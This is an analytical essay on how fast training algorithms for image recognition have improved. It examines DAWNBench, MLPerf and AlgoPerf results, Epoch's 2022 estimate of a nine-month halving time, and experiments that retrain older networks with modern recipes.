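One Amazon server appears repeatedly in the results, which allows comparisons on the same hardware. It has eight V100 chips, Nvidia's successor to models such as the K80. Stanford DAWN's standings from April 2018 show that training ResNet-50 on this server cost $358.22 in January 2018 and $72.40 in April. By February 2019, a team from GE Healthcare had cut the cost to $42.66, according to Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*. The server's price was $24.48 an hour in the last two runs, and probably in the first. The cost of training the same network on the same chips therefore fell by a factor of about eight in 13 months.

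That factor still mixes two kinds of improvement. Howard's team used half-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32 and lets the V100 use its fastest circuits. The number of operations stays the same, so a FLOP count would show no gain. The team also used progressive resizing, which trains the network on small images first and larger ones later. Howard reasoned that a network doesn't need a large picture to learn roughly what a cat looks like, though it may need one to distinguish breeds of dog. Fewer pixels mean fewer operations, so this gain counts as algorithmic.

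A later entry allows a rough estimate of the saving. *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters* (2020) describes how a team from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reached 93% in 28 epochs. They trained for 13 epochs on images 96 pixels square, 11 at 128 pixels, three at the usual 224, and one at 288. A convolutional network's work per image grows roughly in line with the number of pixels, so the whole schedule takes about as much computation as 10.6 epochs at full size. Hernandez and Brown trained for up to 90. By this rough calculation, the training schedule alone reduced the FLOP for ResNet-50 about 8.5-fold, nearly as much as they measured from switching to a better network. The two reductions may not multiply, because EfficientNet might gain less from the same schedule.

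A record on one set of images may also overstate how good a method is if its designers tuned it on those images. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) tested some of the contest's fastest methods on 2,864 new photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. An ordinary ResNet-50 from PyTorch had a top-5 accuracy of 92.2%. The versions trained with progressive resizing scored between 91.3% and 91.9%, so the shortcut lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

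It was also less reliable. When Coleman and colleagues repeated one of these entries five times, only three runs reached 93%, and another entry reached it in four runs out of five. A team can retry until a run succeeds and submit that one, and the listed cost and time don't include the failures. But the time to reach the target varied little between successful runs, so luck can't explain a severalfold saving.

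Coleman and colleagues found that the entries they examined ran at as little as a tenth of their chips' peak speed. On the V100, fast.ai's ResNet-50 spent about 85% of its time in routines that did not use the chip's fastest circuits. Better code could therefore have cut costs sharply again without a better way to train networks.

### Speed from larger clusters

Between the organisers' opening run and the last record, the cost of reaching 93% accuracy fell 150-fold, while training time fell more than 5,500-fold, from over ten days to 2 minutes 38 seconds. A company can shorten training time by adding chips, but this doesn't improve efficiency and usually reduces it.

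In Alibaba's entries from March 2020, training on a single server took 21 minutes 38 seconds and cost $7.43. On 16 servers of the same type, it took 2 minutes 38 seconds and cost $14.42. Sixteen times the hardware made training about eight times faster, so the speed record cost about twice as much as the single-server run.

Training also got faster without larger clusters. In September 2018 a fast.ai team trained ResNet-50 in 18 minutes on 128 V100 chips, and in May 2019 the Chinese technology company Huawei did it in 2 minutes 43 seconds on the same number. Huawei's servers had faster connections between them, and its engineers used different software. The results table doesn't show how much of the speedup came from each, or whether Huawei had also reduced the number of operations.

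MLPerf, which held its first round in December 2018, set stricter rules. Its organisers wanted to compare computer systems, and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that earlier speed claims were hard to compare because companies had used slightly different versions of ResNet-50. MLPerf therefore specifies one version of the network, its starting values, its training schedule and how programs may alter the images. Entrants may adjust some settings, such as batch size, to suit the size of their machine. The target in the first round was 74.9% top-1 accuracy.

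Under these rules, a team couldn't win by inventing a better network or by training on smaller images. A faster MLPerf time mostly reflects better chips, more chips, faster connections between them or better code, so it isn't a good measure of algorithmic progress.

Adding chips can also increase the computation needed for training. Coleman and colleagues compared official first-round ResNet-50 entries on one and on 80 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. To keep so many chips busy, the larger system processed about 16,000 images in each batch instead of 4,000. The network then adjusted its parameters fewer times per epoch and needed 82 epochs instead of 63, which raised the FLOP needed by 30%. As a result, the 80 servers processed images 28 times as fast but completed training only 22 times as fast, in a little over six minutes. They used 3.7 times as many server-hours as the single server, partly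 because they spent about 65% of each epoch exchanging data.

Google won the ResNet-50 category for large systems in the next round, in July 2019, according to AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019). Google, Nvidia and Intel were the only companies to enter under the standard rules. VentureBeat's *MLPerf Google Cloud TPUs and Nvidia break AI training records* adds that Google used TPU Pods, clusters that could combine more than 1,000 chips.

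Vendors' own comparisons can be harder to interpret than the contest results. Google Cloud claims that a 256-chip Pod trained ResNet-50 to 76% top-1 accuracy 200 times faster than a single V100, which means each Google chip did about 0.8 times the work of Nvidia's. Google also left out set-up time and the time spent checking accuracy. After MLPerf's first round, Google published a more even comparison, with 16 chips on each side, though HPCwire's *Nvidia Leads in First MLPerf Benchmarking Round* (2018) notes that Google's system used four additional chips for evaluation.

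### AlgoPerf: fixed chips and fixed networks

The industry group behind MLPerf also produced AlgoPerf, which was designed to measure progress in training algorithms, the part that MLPerf excludes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper that introduced AlgoPerf, argues that this progress had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare algorithms. AlgoPerf fixes the chips, datasets, networks and targets. Entrants supply only the training algorithm, which is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters and a few related choices, such as the batch size and which examples go into each batch. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches each target.

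Two of the nine tasks in the current version use ImageNet. One requires training ResNet-50 to 77.4% top-1 accuracy, and the other requires training a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, to 77.3%. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the first competition, which also included a held-out variant of the ResNet task with different starting values for batch normalisation. An algorithm that worked only on the standard network would have done badly on this variant.

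Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report the latest results, for 13 entries run on four Nvidia A100 chips. Under the self-tuning rules, each entry had to use the same group of settings for all nine tasks. None trained ResNet-50 to the target within the limit of about 21 hours. Four trained the vision transformer to its target, the fastest in about 20 hours. The overall winner, a version of the Schedule-Free AdamW algorithm, met six of the nine targets but missed both ImageNet targets.

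The self-tuning rules reward methods that work without adjustment, while most ImageNet records come from teams that adjusted their settings for that one task, so it would be wrong to conclude that training algorithms for image recognition have got worse. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 groups of settings for each of several algorithms. They estimated that one algorithm, Muon, was about twice as fast on average when they could choose the best settings for each task separately.

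The targets were also demanding. When Kasimbeg and colleagues relaxed every target by 10%, which lowers the ResNet-50 target to about 69.7% accuracy, six of the 13 entries reached it. A version of Schedule-Free AdamW needed 11% of the time limit, while a standard older algorithm needed 43%. That is a fourfold gain at the relaxed target, but no run reached the original target, which is nearly eight percentage points higher.

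Software still affects AlgoPerf's training times, even though every entry runs on the same chips. All four vision-transformer entries that reached the target used a programming library called JAX, while every PyTorch entry failed to reach it. On ResNet-50, the PyTorch entries took between 2.4 and 2.8 times as long per training step as a standard JAX entry, though differences in batch size may explain some of that. The times therefore reflect faster code as well as better algorithms. They also can't yet be used to measure a trend, because the organisers changed both the chips and the time limits after the first competition.

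### Choosing better training data

Google DeepMind, with a method called JEST, and DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, both claim savings from training on better-chosen examples, for models that learn from images paired with captions. These savings are of a different kind from those in the ImageNet records. DAWNBench and MLPerf give every entrant the same images, while a curation company changes the dataset itself. AlgoPerf lets an algorithm choose which examples to use in each batch but not replace the dataset.

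The multiplier from data selection depends heavily on the baseline. A model trained on carelessly collected captions leaves more room for improvement than one trained on already filtered data. Choosing the examples also takes computation, especially if another model has to score them first, and a multiplier based only on the final training run omits this. The saving may be real and valuable to a customer, but it can't be added to a trend measured on ImageNet's fixed 1.28 million images.

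The table sets out what each kind of figure holds fixed and what it allows to vary.

| Figure | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown's tenfold saving in FLOP | ImageNet; 92.9% top-5 accuracy | Network; length of training |
| DAWNBench cost | ImageNet; 93% top-5 accuracy; no spot discounts | Network; training procedure; chips; code; hourly price |
| DAWNBench time | ImageNet; 93% top-5 accuracy | Network; training procedure; chips and their number; code |
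| MLPerf image-classification time | ImageNet; target accuracy; ResNet-50; most of the training procedure | Chips and their number; connections; code; batch size |
| AlgoPerf time | Datasets; networks; targets; chips | Training algorithm; batch size; programming library |
| Savings from data selection | Usually a score on chosen tests | Training data; baseline; whether the cost of selection counts |

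## Epoch's 2022 estimate: a statistical model of published ImageNet results

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results rather than training networks themselves. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. They published the study in December 2022 and revised it in August 2023. Readers can check the main result with simple arithmetic, using the coefficients in the revised version.

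### Which models they counted

Erdil and Besiroglu built their set of 124 models by extending the ImageNet part of an earlier survey, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks to find out how far progress in deep learning depends on computing power. Many of those papers gave no details of the computation involved.

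Epoch took at most three models from any paper. Without that limit, a paper presenting one design in ten sizes would have counted ten times. Epoch left out re-implementations, which are hard to date because a network designed in 2014 and trained again in 2020 may owe some of its accuracy to newer training methods. It also left out models found by architecture search, which excluded EfficientNet-b0, the last network in OpenAI's trend.

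The model uses the year as a stand-in for better algorithms. If every laboratory had increased its compute at the same pace, the model could not have separated the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. A reader made this point in *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of the study on the online forum LessWrong, and one of the two researchers agreed. The estimate depends on some teams using far more compute than others in the same year.

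### Two curves multiplied together

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line would eventually give impossible predictions. Erdil and Besiroglu used logistic curves, which are S-shaped and level off at 0 and 1. The formula for the curve is S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Their model multiplies two of them:

predicted accuracy = S(compute term) × S(data term)

compute term = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute)

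data term = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + b × ln(data)

Compute and data are multiples of AlexNet's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient b is about 0.05, judging by the yearly rate for data that the study reports. Each term combines a physical quantity with time, so the two terms represent effective compute and effective data.

For AlexNet in 2012, the number of years is zero and both logarithms are log 1, which is also zero, so only the intercepts, 0.889 and 1.783, remain. S(0.889) is 0.709 and S(1.783) is 0.856, and their product is 0.607. The model therefore predicts 61% top-1 accuracy, while AlexNet actually got about 63%.

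Suppose a team in 2019 trained a network with AlexNet's compute and images. Seven years of algorithmic progress raise the compute term to 2.002 and the data term to 1.916. The curves give 0.881 and 0.872, for a predicted accuracy of 77%. The whole gain of 16 percentage points comes from better algorithms, with about 15 of those points coming from the compute curve.

Because the model multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either input limits the result. With unlimited compute, the first curve reaches 1, but a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's images would still get only 86% accuracy. That ceiling rises to just under 88% by 2021. The best networks trained only on ImageNet came close to it that year, reaching about 87% with finite compute, so the model, which describes the average published network, probably underestimates the best ones.

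When both curves are close to 1, the formula simplifies to a scaling law, an equation in which error falls as a power of compute and data. The error is then roughly the sum of a part that depends on compute and a part that depends on data. A year of better algorithms removes about 15% of the compute part, more than the roughly 10% removed by doubling the compute.

### From the coefficients to nine months

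The halving time follows from the same comparison. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to the compute term. Better algorithms add 0.159 a year. The time they need to add as much as one doubling is

0.154 × ln 2 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead report a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. These figures come from bootstrapping, which measures how much a result depends on which data points happened to be available. A computer draws a new sample from the dataset at random, allowing the same model to appear several times, and fits the equation again. After many repetitions, the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain the original estimate is, and their average is the reported 8.95 months.

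That average is higher than 8.1 months mainly because halving time is inversely proportional to the yearly rate, so a few samples with a small yearly term produce very long halving times and pull the average up. Suppose three samples give yearly rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 natural-log points. The average rate is 1.0, which corresponds to a halving time of 8.3 months, but the individual halving times are 16.6, 8.3 and 5.5 months, which average 10.2. Neither figure is wrong, and a difference of less than a month is trivial next to the width of the interval.

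Over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, the compute needed would have fallen about tenfold with a halving time of 25.40 months and about 13-million-fold with one of 3.55 months. The interval easily includes OpenAI's 16 months. It also includes 24 months, the pace of Moore's law. The central estimate is more than twice as fast as Moore's law, but the data can't quite rule out that algorithms improved no faster than chips.

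The paper also reports that algorithmic progress expands effective compute by 100.96% a year. That percentage is a rate in natural logarithms, calculated by dividing the yearly coefficient by the compute coefficient. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or 2.74, each year. It doubles every 8.2 months, rather than the roughly 12 months that an ordinary 100.96% annual increase would imply.

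The confidence interval for this rate is 24.60% to 215.18%, which converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months. This should match the paper's main interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months, but it doesn't. The two may come from separate bootstrap runs, since the extremes of a skewed distribution can shift a good deal between runs. The slow end of the estimate is therefore even less certain than the main interval suggests.

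The halving time for a particular accuracy is slightly shorter than 8.1 months, because algorithms also improve the data term. Matching the 77% that the model predicts for 2019 would have taken about 4,000 times AlexNet's compute in 2012, since the extra compute would also have had to make up for the missing progress on data. Over seven years, that is a halving in required compute every seven months.

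### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also wanted to know how much of the progress since AlexNet came from algorithms, how much from compute and how much from data. These contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the order in which the improvements come. An extra unit of compute raises accuracy much more when accuracy is low than when it is near its maximum.

One solution to this problem is to use Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the earnings when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

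With the coefficients above, for example, the model predicts 60.7% accuracy for AlexNet and 81.7% for a 2019 network trained on the same images with 100 times the compute, a gain of 21 percentage points. It predicts 76.8% with the new algorithms alone and 71.2% with the extra compute alone.

| Order of arrival | Points added by algorithms | Points added by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 16.1 | 4.9 |
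| Compute first | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13.3 | 7.7 |

Algorithms account for 63% of the improvement and compute for 37%. Adding data as a third contributor increases the number of orderings to average over from two to six.

Erdil and Besiroglu did this for eleven pairs of well-known networks, and the table shows eight of them. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to the ResNets. BiT-L, a large ResNet, and ViT-e, a large vision transformer, were both trained on far larger image collections before being adapted to ImageNet.

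| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

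The share attributed to algorithms ranges from 25% to 71%, depending on the pair of models compared. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives overall figures of roughly 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data. These are close to the results for pairs that start with AlexNet and end with one of the recent large models. For pairs that start with ResNet-50, the share for algorithms is about a third.

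Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from this pattern that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. The share of algorithms falls because the designers of BiT-L and ViT-e used so much more compute and data than their predecessors. The fall isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down, because the model assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year.

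The paper's list of accuracy gains for these pairs appears to contain two misprints. It lists drops in top-1 error of 23.7 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, which add up to 34.1, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The other rows imply that the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 was 13.8 points, not 23.7, and that the gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 was 17.6, not 24.0. The shares attributed to algorithms and compute are probably unaffected, because applying the published coefficients to OpenAI's compute figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 gives 66% for algorithms and 34% for compute, almost exactly what the paper reports.

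A percentage point is harder to gain at 90% accuracy than at 60%, which is another possible objection to averaging percentage points. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log odds, a scale that stretches out as accuracy nears 100%. The shares barely changed. For AlexNet to ViT-e, the share attributed to algorithms fell from 42% to 40%.

Participants in *revisiting algorithmic progress* disagreed about what the shares mean for policy. One took them as a sign that a ban on larger training runs would at most roughly double the time until advanced AI, because algorithms would keep improving. A critic replied that compute causes algorithmic progress, since researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and that a comparison of finished models can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The first participant answered that these experiments are mostly small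 runs, which the ban would not affect. A third thought that some techniques have to be shown to work at large scale, and that nobody had studied the question systematically.

The critic is right that the study can't show how fast algorithms would have improved without the extra compute. Its dataset includes the compute used in final training runs but omits the experiments that led to them. The Shapley shares divide up a gain that has already happened, in a decade when compute and algorithms grew together. Without the extra compute, the rate of improvement would have depended on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

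### Saving compute or saving data

Better algorithms could help a network get more out of each operation or each image. The yearly terms in the model's two curves represent these two gains. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms expand effective data by 37.64% a year, again as a logarithmic rate, compared with 100.96% for effective compute. The confidence interval for data, −46.95% to 134.46%, includes zero, so the study can't establish that algorithms made better use of data.

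Progress in using compute and progress in using data differ more in their contribution to accuracy than in their rates. Across the eleven pairs, better use of compute accounts for between four and eleven times as much of the gain as better use of data. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, it accounts for 59.7% of the improvement, and better use of data for 5.2%. This is because the coefficients put AlexNet's compute curve at 0.709 and its data curve at 0.856, which leaves more room to improve on compute. A hundred times more compute would raise the predicted accuracy by more than ten points, compared with about two for a hundred times more images.

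The model's estimate of the effect of data is also much less reliable. One of the researchers notes in the LessWrong discussion that more than half of the networks trained on the same 1.28 million images, which leaves little variation to estimate it from. Teams that used more images usually trained on a larger, more varied collection first and then adapted the network to ImageNet. An extra million of those images may help less than an extra million from ImageNet. The researchers tried adding a term for this difference, but it did not improve the model.

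It is fairly safe to conclude that algorithms saved a lot of compute. Whether they saved much data is an open question, and it is hard to answer with a dataset in which most teams use the same images.

### Weak points of the model

The fitting procedure searches for the coefficients that make the published results most probable, but several quite different sets of coefficients fit the data about equally well. In 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples, depending on the version of the model, the search ended up at a different one of these sets. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the standard formula for error margins was unreliable in this situation, so they used bootstrapping instead.

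They also used regularising priors, which penalise coefficients that stray too far from values the researchers consider plausible. This is a reasonable way to keep a model stable when data are scarce, but the result depends more on the penalties when the data are less informative.

Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately assumed a constant rate of progress. They could have estimated a separate level of efficiency for each year, which would have revealed any acceleration or slowdown, but those estimates would have been very noisy because there were so few models, most of them from the later years. They warn readers not to take their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

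The model also assumes that a year of better algorithms is worth the same multiple of compute to everyone. Its equation adds the yearly term to the compute term, which excludes algorithmic gains that depend on the amount of compute. When a reader asked how far compute and algorithms can replace each other, one of the researchers answered that the model assumes they can, and that nothing in the data supports or contradicts this. Testing the assumption would require unusual cases that few people publish, such as a modern method with very little compute or an old one with a great deal. He added that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, which suggests that the assumption fails at the extremes. He advised against using the model to predict the performance of any network with an unusual mix of compute, data and algorithms.

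Errors in the compute figures may matter more than any of this. When a paper gave too little detail to count operations, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If actual utilisation rose over the years as programmers wrote better code, later models used more operations than the dataset shows, and some of that improvement would be counted as algorithmic progress. The effect is probably small, since a rise from 30% to 45% over seven years would add about 0.06 log points a year to a rate of about 1.

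Random errors could bias the estimate more. Noise in a measured quantity usually makes its effect look weaker than it is, so the compute coefficient of 0.154 may be too low. The statistical model would then attribute part of compute's effect to the year, because later image models also tended to use more compute. Both distortions make algorithmic progress look faster. For example, if the true compute coefficient were 0.20 and the true yearly term 0.12, the halving time would be about 14 months. There is no way to tell from the published results how large this error is, but it gives some reason to think that nine months is more likely to be too short than too long.

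Finally, the model assumes that unlimited compute and data would lead to 100% accuracy, but some of ImageNet's labels are wrong (1% to 2% or more, according to one of the researchers). The assumption hardly affects an estimate of past progress, but it would matter to anyone who extended the curves much beyond 90% accuracy.

The same researcher says bluntly that ImageNet is a poor benchmark, and that the team chose it only because nobody had tested older models on better ones. He thinks part of the progress on it is "overlearning", meaning improvement that doesn't carry over to other tasks. He cites experiments on networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images. These networks score lower on ImageNet than ordinary ones but do better when researchers adapt them to other image collections. Tricks that suit ImageNet in particular would count as algorithmic progress in the study,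 since they raise accuracy without extra compute or data. Partly for this reason, he recommends against using a point estimate of about one doubling a year to forecast when more general AI will arrive.

### Estimates before and since

Thompson and colleagues had already made a similar estimate with a simpler equation. They found that ImageNet error fell by about 7% with each doubling of compute, and that compute alone explained 43% of the variation between models. Adding the year explained another 12%. In the expanded equation, three years of algorithmic progress reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which implies a halving time of 10.8 months.

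The agreement with nine months is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Erdil and Besiroglu built on the same data, so the two results are not independent. Thompson and colleagues also appear to have counted the computation for a single pass through the network for this estimate, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu counted the total for training. A method that needs fewer epochs would therefore count as a saving only in Erdil and Besiroglu's study. Thompson and colleagues treated their figure as a rough check. They thought it might apply more to matching existing results than to setting new records, and that better algorithms might themselves require more computing power.

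Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of this kind for image recognition. Erdil, Besiroglu and other researchers turned to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still used the 2022 study's rate for image recognition, a halving every nine months.

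## Old image networks retrained with newer methods

Erdil and Besiroglu's yearly terms combine the effects of better network designs and better training methods. Several teams have separated the two by retraining networks from 1989 and 2015 with selected modern changes. Much of the gain in accuracy came from the training recipe (the settings and techniques used to train a network) rather than the network's design. Some of the improvements help small networks little or not at all.

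### A digit reader from 1989

Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. It had only 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022. The original images are probably lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection, to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, fewer than the 102 that LeCun's team reported. He then added newer techniques one after another.

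| Change (each row keeps the earlier ones) | Passes through the data | Test error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing among classes | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

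The techniques removed 61% of the mistakes without any new training images. The final version made 80 passes through the data instead of 23, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the experiment as needing no extra compute. Karpathy estimated that the extra passes would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve. Extra passes had barely helped when he tried them without the new techniques, because the network was already memorising its training images. The shifts and dropout made memorising harder, so the extra passes became useful. He did not test the full set of techniques at 23 passes, so we can't tell how much they would have achieved without the extra training.

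Karpathy also trained the 1989 network with the old methods on a larger set of 50,000 images for 100 passes, and it made 54 mistakes. That run processed about 30 times as many images as the original, counting repeats, but made more mistakes than the run with the new techniques, which processed only 3.5 times as many. With both the larger dataset and the new techniques, the network made 24 mistakes.

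Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer with roughly the same number of parameters and operations as LeCun's network, but it couldn't match the convolutional design. He gives no score for it, so this is weak evidence about transformers. He remarks that residual connections and normalisation, two of the techniques that OpenAI's study credits for progress after 2012, only become relevant in much larger networks. A researcher who had learned of them in 1989 would have gained little until computers could train networks of that size. Karpathy published his code, and students repeat the experiment in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a teaching exercise adapted from his post.

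### A 2015 network with a 2021 recipe

Tests of this kind on ImageNet usually use ResNet-50. With PyTorch's older recipe, it reaches 76.1% top-1 accuracy after 90 epochs. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the network the same and changed only how they trained it. They used a newer rule for adjusting parameters, blended pairs of training images, and scored each class separately so that a blended image could count as both a dog and a sofa.

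The recipe has three versions. The longest runs for 600 epochs and reaches 80.4%, using about 6.7 times as much compute as the older recipe. A 300-epoch version reaches 79.8% with about 3.3 times as much. The shortest runs for 100 epochs on images 160 pixels square instead of 224, which halves the compute per image. It reaches 78.1% with only about 57% of the older recipe's compute, so the new techniques add at least two percentage points without any extra compute. Gaining another 2.3 points, by using the longest version instead of the shortest, takes nearly 12 times as much compute.

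Wightman and colleagues applied the same recipes to smaller and larger ResNets without adjusting them.

| Network | Billion operations per image | Older recipe | New recipe, 100 epochs | New recipe, 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 69.8% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7 | 73.3% | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 76.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.9 | 77.4% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
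| ResNet-152 | 11.6 | 78.3% | 80.6% | 82.0% |

The short recipe helped only the larger networks. It made the two smallest worse and improved the three largest by at least two points. Someone who tested it only on ResNet-18 would have concluded that it was a step backwards, at least at that budget.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the compute saved. ResNet-50 with the short recipe comes within 0.2 points of ResNet-152 with the older one. If PyTorch trained ResNet-152 for the usual 90 epochs, it used about five times as much compute as ResNet-50 did with the short recipe. A fivefold saving between the end of 2015 and late 2021 would be a halving about every two and a half years from the recipe alone. This is only one comparison at one level of accuracy, and part of the saving comes from the smaller images. But it suggests that a halving time of nine or 16 months requires better designs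 as well as better training.

### Longer training can backfire

In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues did a similar experiment with ResNet-200, a much deeper network, and recorded the accuracy after each change. Accuracy started at 79.0%. A smoother learning-rate schedule raised it to 79.3%, but then training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered it to 78.8%. Like Karpathy's digit reader, the network was overfitting, meaning it learned details of its training images that didn't carry over to new ones.

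The extra epochs helped only after Bello and colleagues added several forms of regularisation, techniques that discourage overfitting. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give each image's label a probability slightly below 100%, added 1.3 points. Random distortions of the images added 0.4. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but reducing weight decay, an older penalty on large parameters, then raised it by 1.5. With all the training changes, the same network reached 82.2%, and two small changes to its design raised that to 83.4%.

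Bello and colleagues attribute 3.2 of the 4.4 points of improvement, or about three quarters, to training methods. That share depends on the order in which the changes were made, as in the earlier example with Shapley values. Reducing weight decay added 1.5 points in their sequence, but it would be misleading to list it as an improvement of that size, because its effect depends on the other regularisation in use. In a separate test on images held back from the training set, the same reduction lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by 0.8 points when the network had no other regularisation, and raised it by only 0.2 points when it had the full set of regularisation methods.

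The same problem makes it hard to say how much of the gain is due to longer training. On its own, training for 350 epochs lowered accuracy by half a point. With regularisation, the effect was presumably a good deal better, but Bello and colleagues don't report results for the final recipe at 90 epochs. The best evidence comes from comparing the recipes of Wightman and colleagues, in which a short schedule gives roughly half of ResNet-50's improvement and the other half takes several times the compute.

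Some of these techniques would look useless by OpenAI's measure, the compute needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Wightman and colleagues note that two of them improve the final result but slow down the early stages of training, and they left both out of the short recipe. One of the two repeats each image several times within a batch with different distortions. A network that only has to reach AlexNet's accuracy spends its whole run in those early stages. Much of the work on training since 2015 aimed at the last few points of accuracy, and by OpenAI's measure it would show up as no progress or even as a loss.

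### How much of the transformer's lead was training

Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks in the early 2020s. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review, recounts the original experiments, in which a transformer pulled ahead of a large ResNet as the set of pre-training images grew. Pre-training means training a network on one large collection before adapting it to the task of interest (fine-tuning). The usual explanation is that a convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together. These assumptions help when data are scarce, but a transformer can learn its own rules if it has enough data.

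But the teams behind the transformers had also adopted new training recipes. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to the one used for Swin, a leading transformer. This raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, closing just over half of the gap to the smallest Swin's 81.3%. The new recipe ran for 300 epochs instead of 90, so some of this gain came from extra compute.

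They then changed the design of ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a transformer, without adding attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image. Some changes were large, such as widening the filters from 3 × 3 points to 7 × 7. Removing most of the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, seemed trivial but added 0.7 points, as much as the larger filters did. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% with about the same number of operations per image as Swin. According to Liu and colleagues, other researchers had already studied each change separately, but nobody had combined them all.

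By this accounting, the recipe contributed 2.7 points and the design 3.2. Wightman and colleagues used a better recipe to reach 79.8% with the same ResNet-50 and the same 300 epochs. With that result as the baseline, the recipe contributed 3.7 points and the design 2.2, unless their recipe would also have improved ConvNeXt. In Bello and colleagues' ResNet-200 results, design accounted for about a quarter of the improvement, but they tried only two small design changes. Overall, training seems to deserve between about half and three quarters of the credit for these improvements on the 2015 ResNets. These experiments don't cover the step from AlexNet to ResNet, where design may well have contributed a larger share.

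### Does the ranking change with compute?

Liu and colleagues found that ConvNeXt was more accurate than Swin, a transformer, by 0.8 points at 4.5 billion operations per image, 0.1 points at 8.7 billion and 0.3 points at 15.4 billion. A modified ConvNeXt was within 0.2 points of the original type of vision transformer at each of three sizes. ConvNeXt still led Swin slightly after pre-training on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, although transformers were thought to have an advantage with more data.

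Pre-training on the 14 million images did change another ranking. When both were trained on ImageNet alone, EfficientNetV2-L, a convolutional network designed partly by automated search, scored 85.7%, and the ConvNeXt closest to it in operations per image scored 85.1%. After pre-training, both scored 86.8%, and the ConvNeXt used about 15% fewer operations per image.

Training length can also reverse a ranking. When trained with Wightman and colleagues' recipes for 100 epochs, ResNet-50 beat ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, by 4.3 points. Its lead was only 0.2 points at 300 epochs, and ViT-S led by 0.2 at 600. The 100-epoch recipe also used smaller images, which may have hurt the transformer more. The last two differences are close to what chance could produce. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with different random starting points, its accuracy ranged from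 79.5% to 80.0%.

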